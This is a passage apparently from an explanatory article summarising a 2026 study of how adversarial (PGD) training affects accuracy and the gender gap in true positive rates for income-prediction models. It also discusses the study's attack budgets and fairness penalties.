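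The same can happen with people. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) uses a standard dataset of 45,222 people to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The models aren't given a person's sex, but the test compares the models' results for men and women. The attacker may change six numerical inputs, such as age and hours worked, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

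They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, with and without PGD training, on three random splits of the data. The table shows means and standard deviations when every item is attacked. The gap is in percentage points and the other figures are in per cent. The FPRs are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Under attack | Logistic, original | Logistic, retrained | Network, original | Network, retrained |
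|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 64.1 ± 0.5 | 71.9 ± 0.3 | 62.8 ± 0.3 | 74.2 ± 0.3 |
| TPR, men | 49.2 ± 0.8 | 54.9 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.6 | 59.3 ± 1.0 |
| TPR, women | 35.2 ± 4.2 | 38.9 ± 4.2 | 43.8 ± 4.9 | 49.4 ± 4.1 |
| TPR gap, men minus women | 14.0 ± 4.8 | 16.1 ± 4.4 | 6.4 ± 5.1 | 9.9 ± 5.0 |
| FPR, men | 26.6 | 12.6 | 32.5 | 13.1 |
| FPR, women | 6.6 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 3.4 |

PGD training raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the two classes' TPRs) by 7.77 points for logistic regression and 11.45 points for the network. A change of threshold alone cannot explain this gain, because the TPR rose while the FPR fell. High-earning women also became harder to misclassify, but high-earning men improved more, so the gap between the sexes did not narrow.

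The spread of about five points comes mostly from differences between splits, so it doesn't show that the change in the gap is noise. Both models in each comparison used the same split, and the gap widened in all six comparisons, by 3.7, 1.7 and 0.9 points for logistic regression and by 3.3, 3.3 and 3.8 points for the network. The 95% intervals for the average change are about −1.6 to 5.7 points for logistic regression and 2.8 to 4.1 points for the network. The network's interval is probably too narrow, because there are only three splits and their test sets overlap.

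On clean data, TPR also fell more for women than for men. With logistic regression, it dropped by about nine points for women and four for men. With the network, it dropped by 2.5 points for women and 1.7 for men.

Rivas and Frank gave the training attack a nominal budget of 0.3, but it started from the unaltered input and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move an input by at most 0.10, as they acknowledge. The test attack used larger steps and could reach the full 0.3. The results therefore describe training at about a third of the tested budget. Training at the full budget might have widened the gap further or narrowed it.

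The test attack is less of a worry, at least for logistic regression. In a linear model, increasing an input always moves the score in the same direction, so the best attack moves every input as far as allowed, and PGD finds it easily. PGD is not guaranteed to find the best attack on the network.

Rivas and Frank also tried a kind of adversarial training that needs less computation, in which the manipulated examples come from the original model and stay fixed. The network's balanced accuracy under a fresh attack was 4.5%, far below the undefended network's 62.8%. Lobascio and colleagues trained their detector on fixed examples of this kind and never attacked it directly.

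One possible remedy is to penalise the model for predicting high earnings more often for one sex than for the other. This equalises the wrong thing if the aim is equal TPRs. For a group with prevalence π, the share of people the model flags is

$$\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

The published rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data are high earners. A perfect model would flag those shares, so a model that flags equal shares of men and women must misclassify some people.

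With a moderate penalty, logistic regression's TPR under attack rose from 38.9% to 42.3% for women and fell from 54.9% to 39.5% for men. The gap narrowed mostly because the model did worse on men. In the network, the gap reversed, with a TPR of 57.3% for women and 47.6% for men. With the strictest penalty, the TPR for women was about 20 points higher than for men in logistic regression and 23 points higher in the network.
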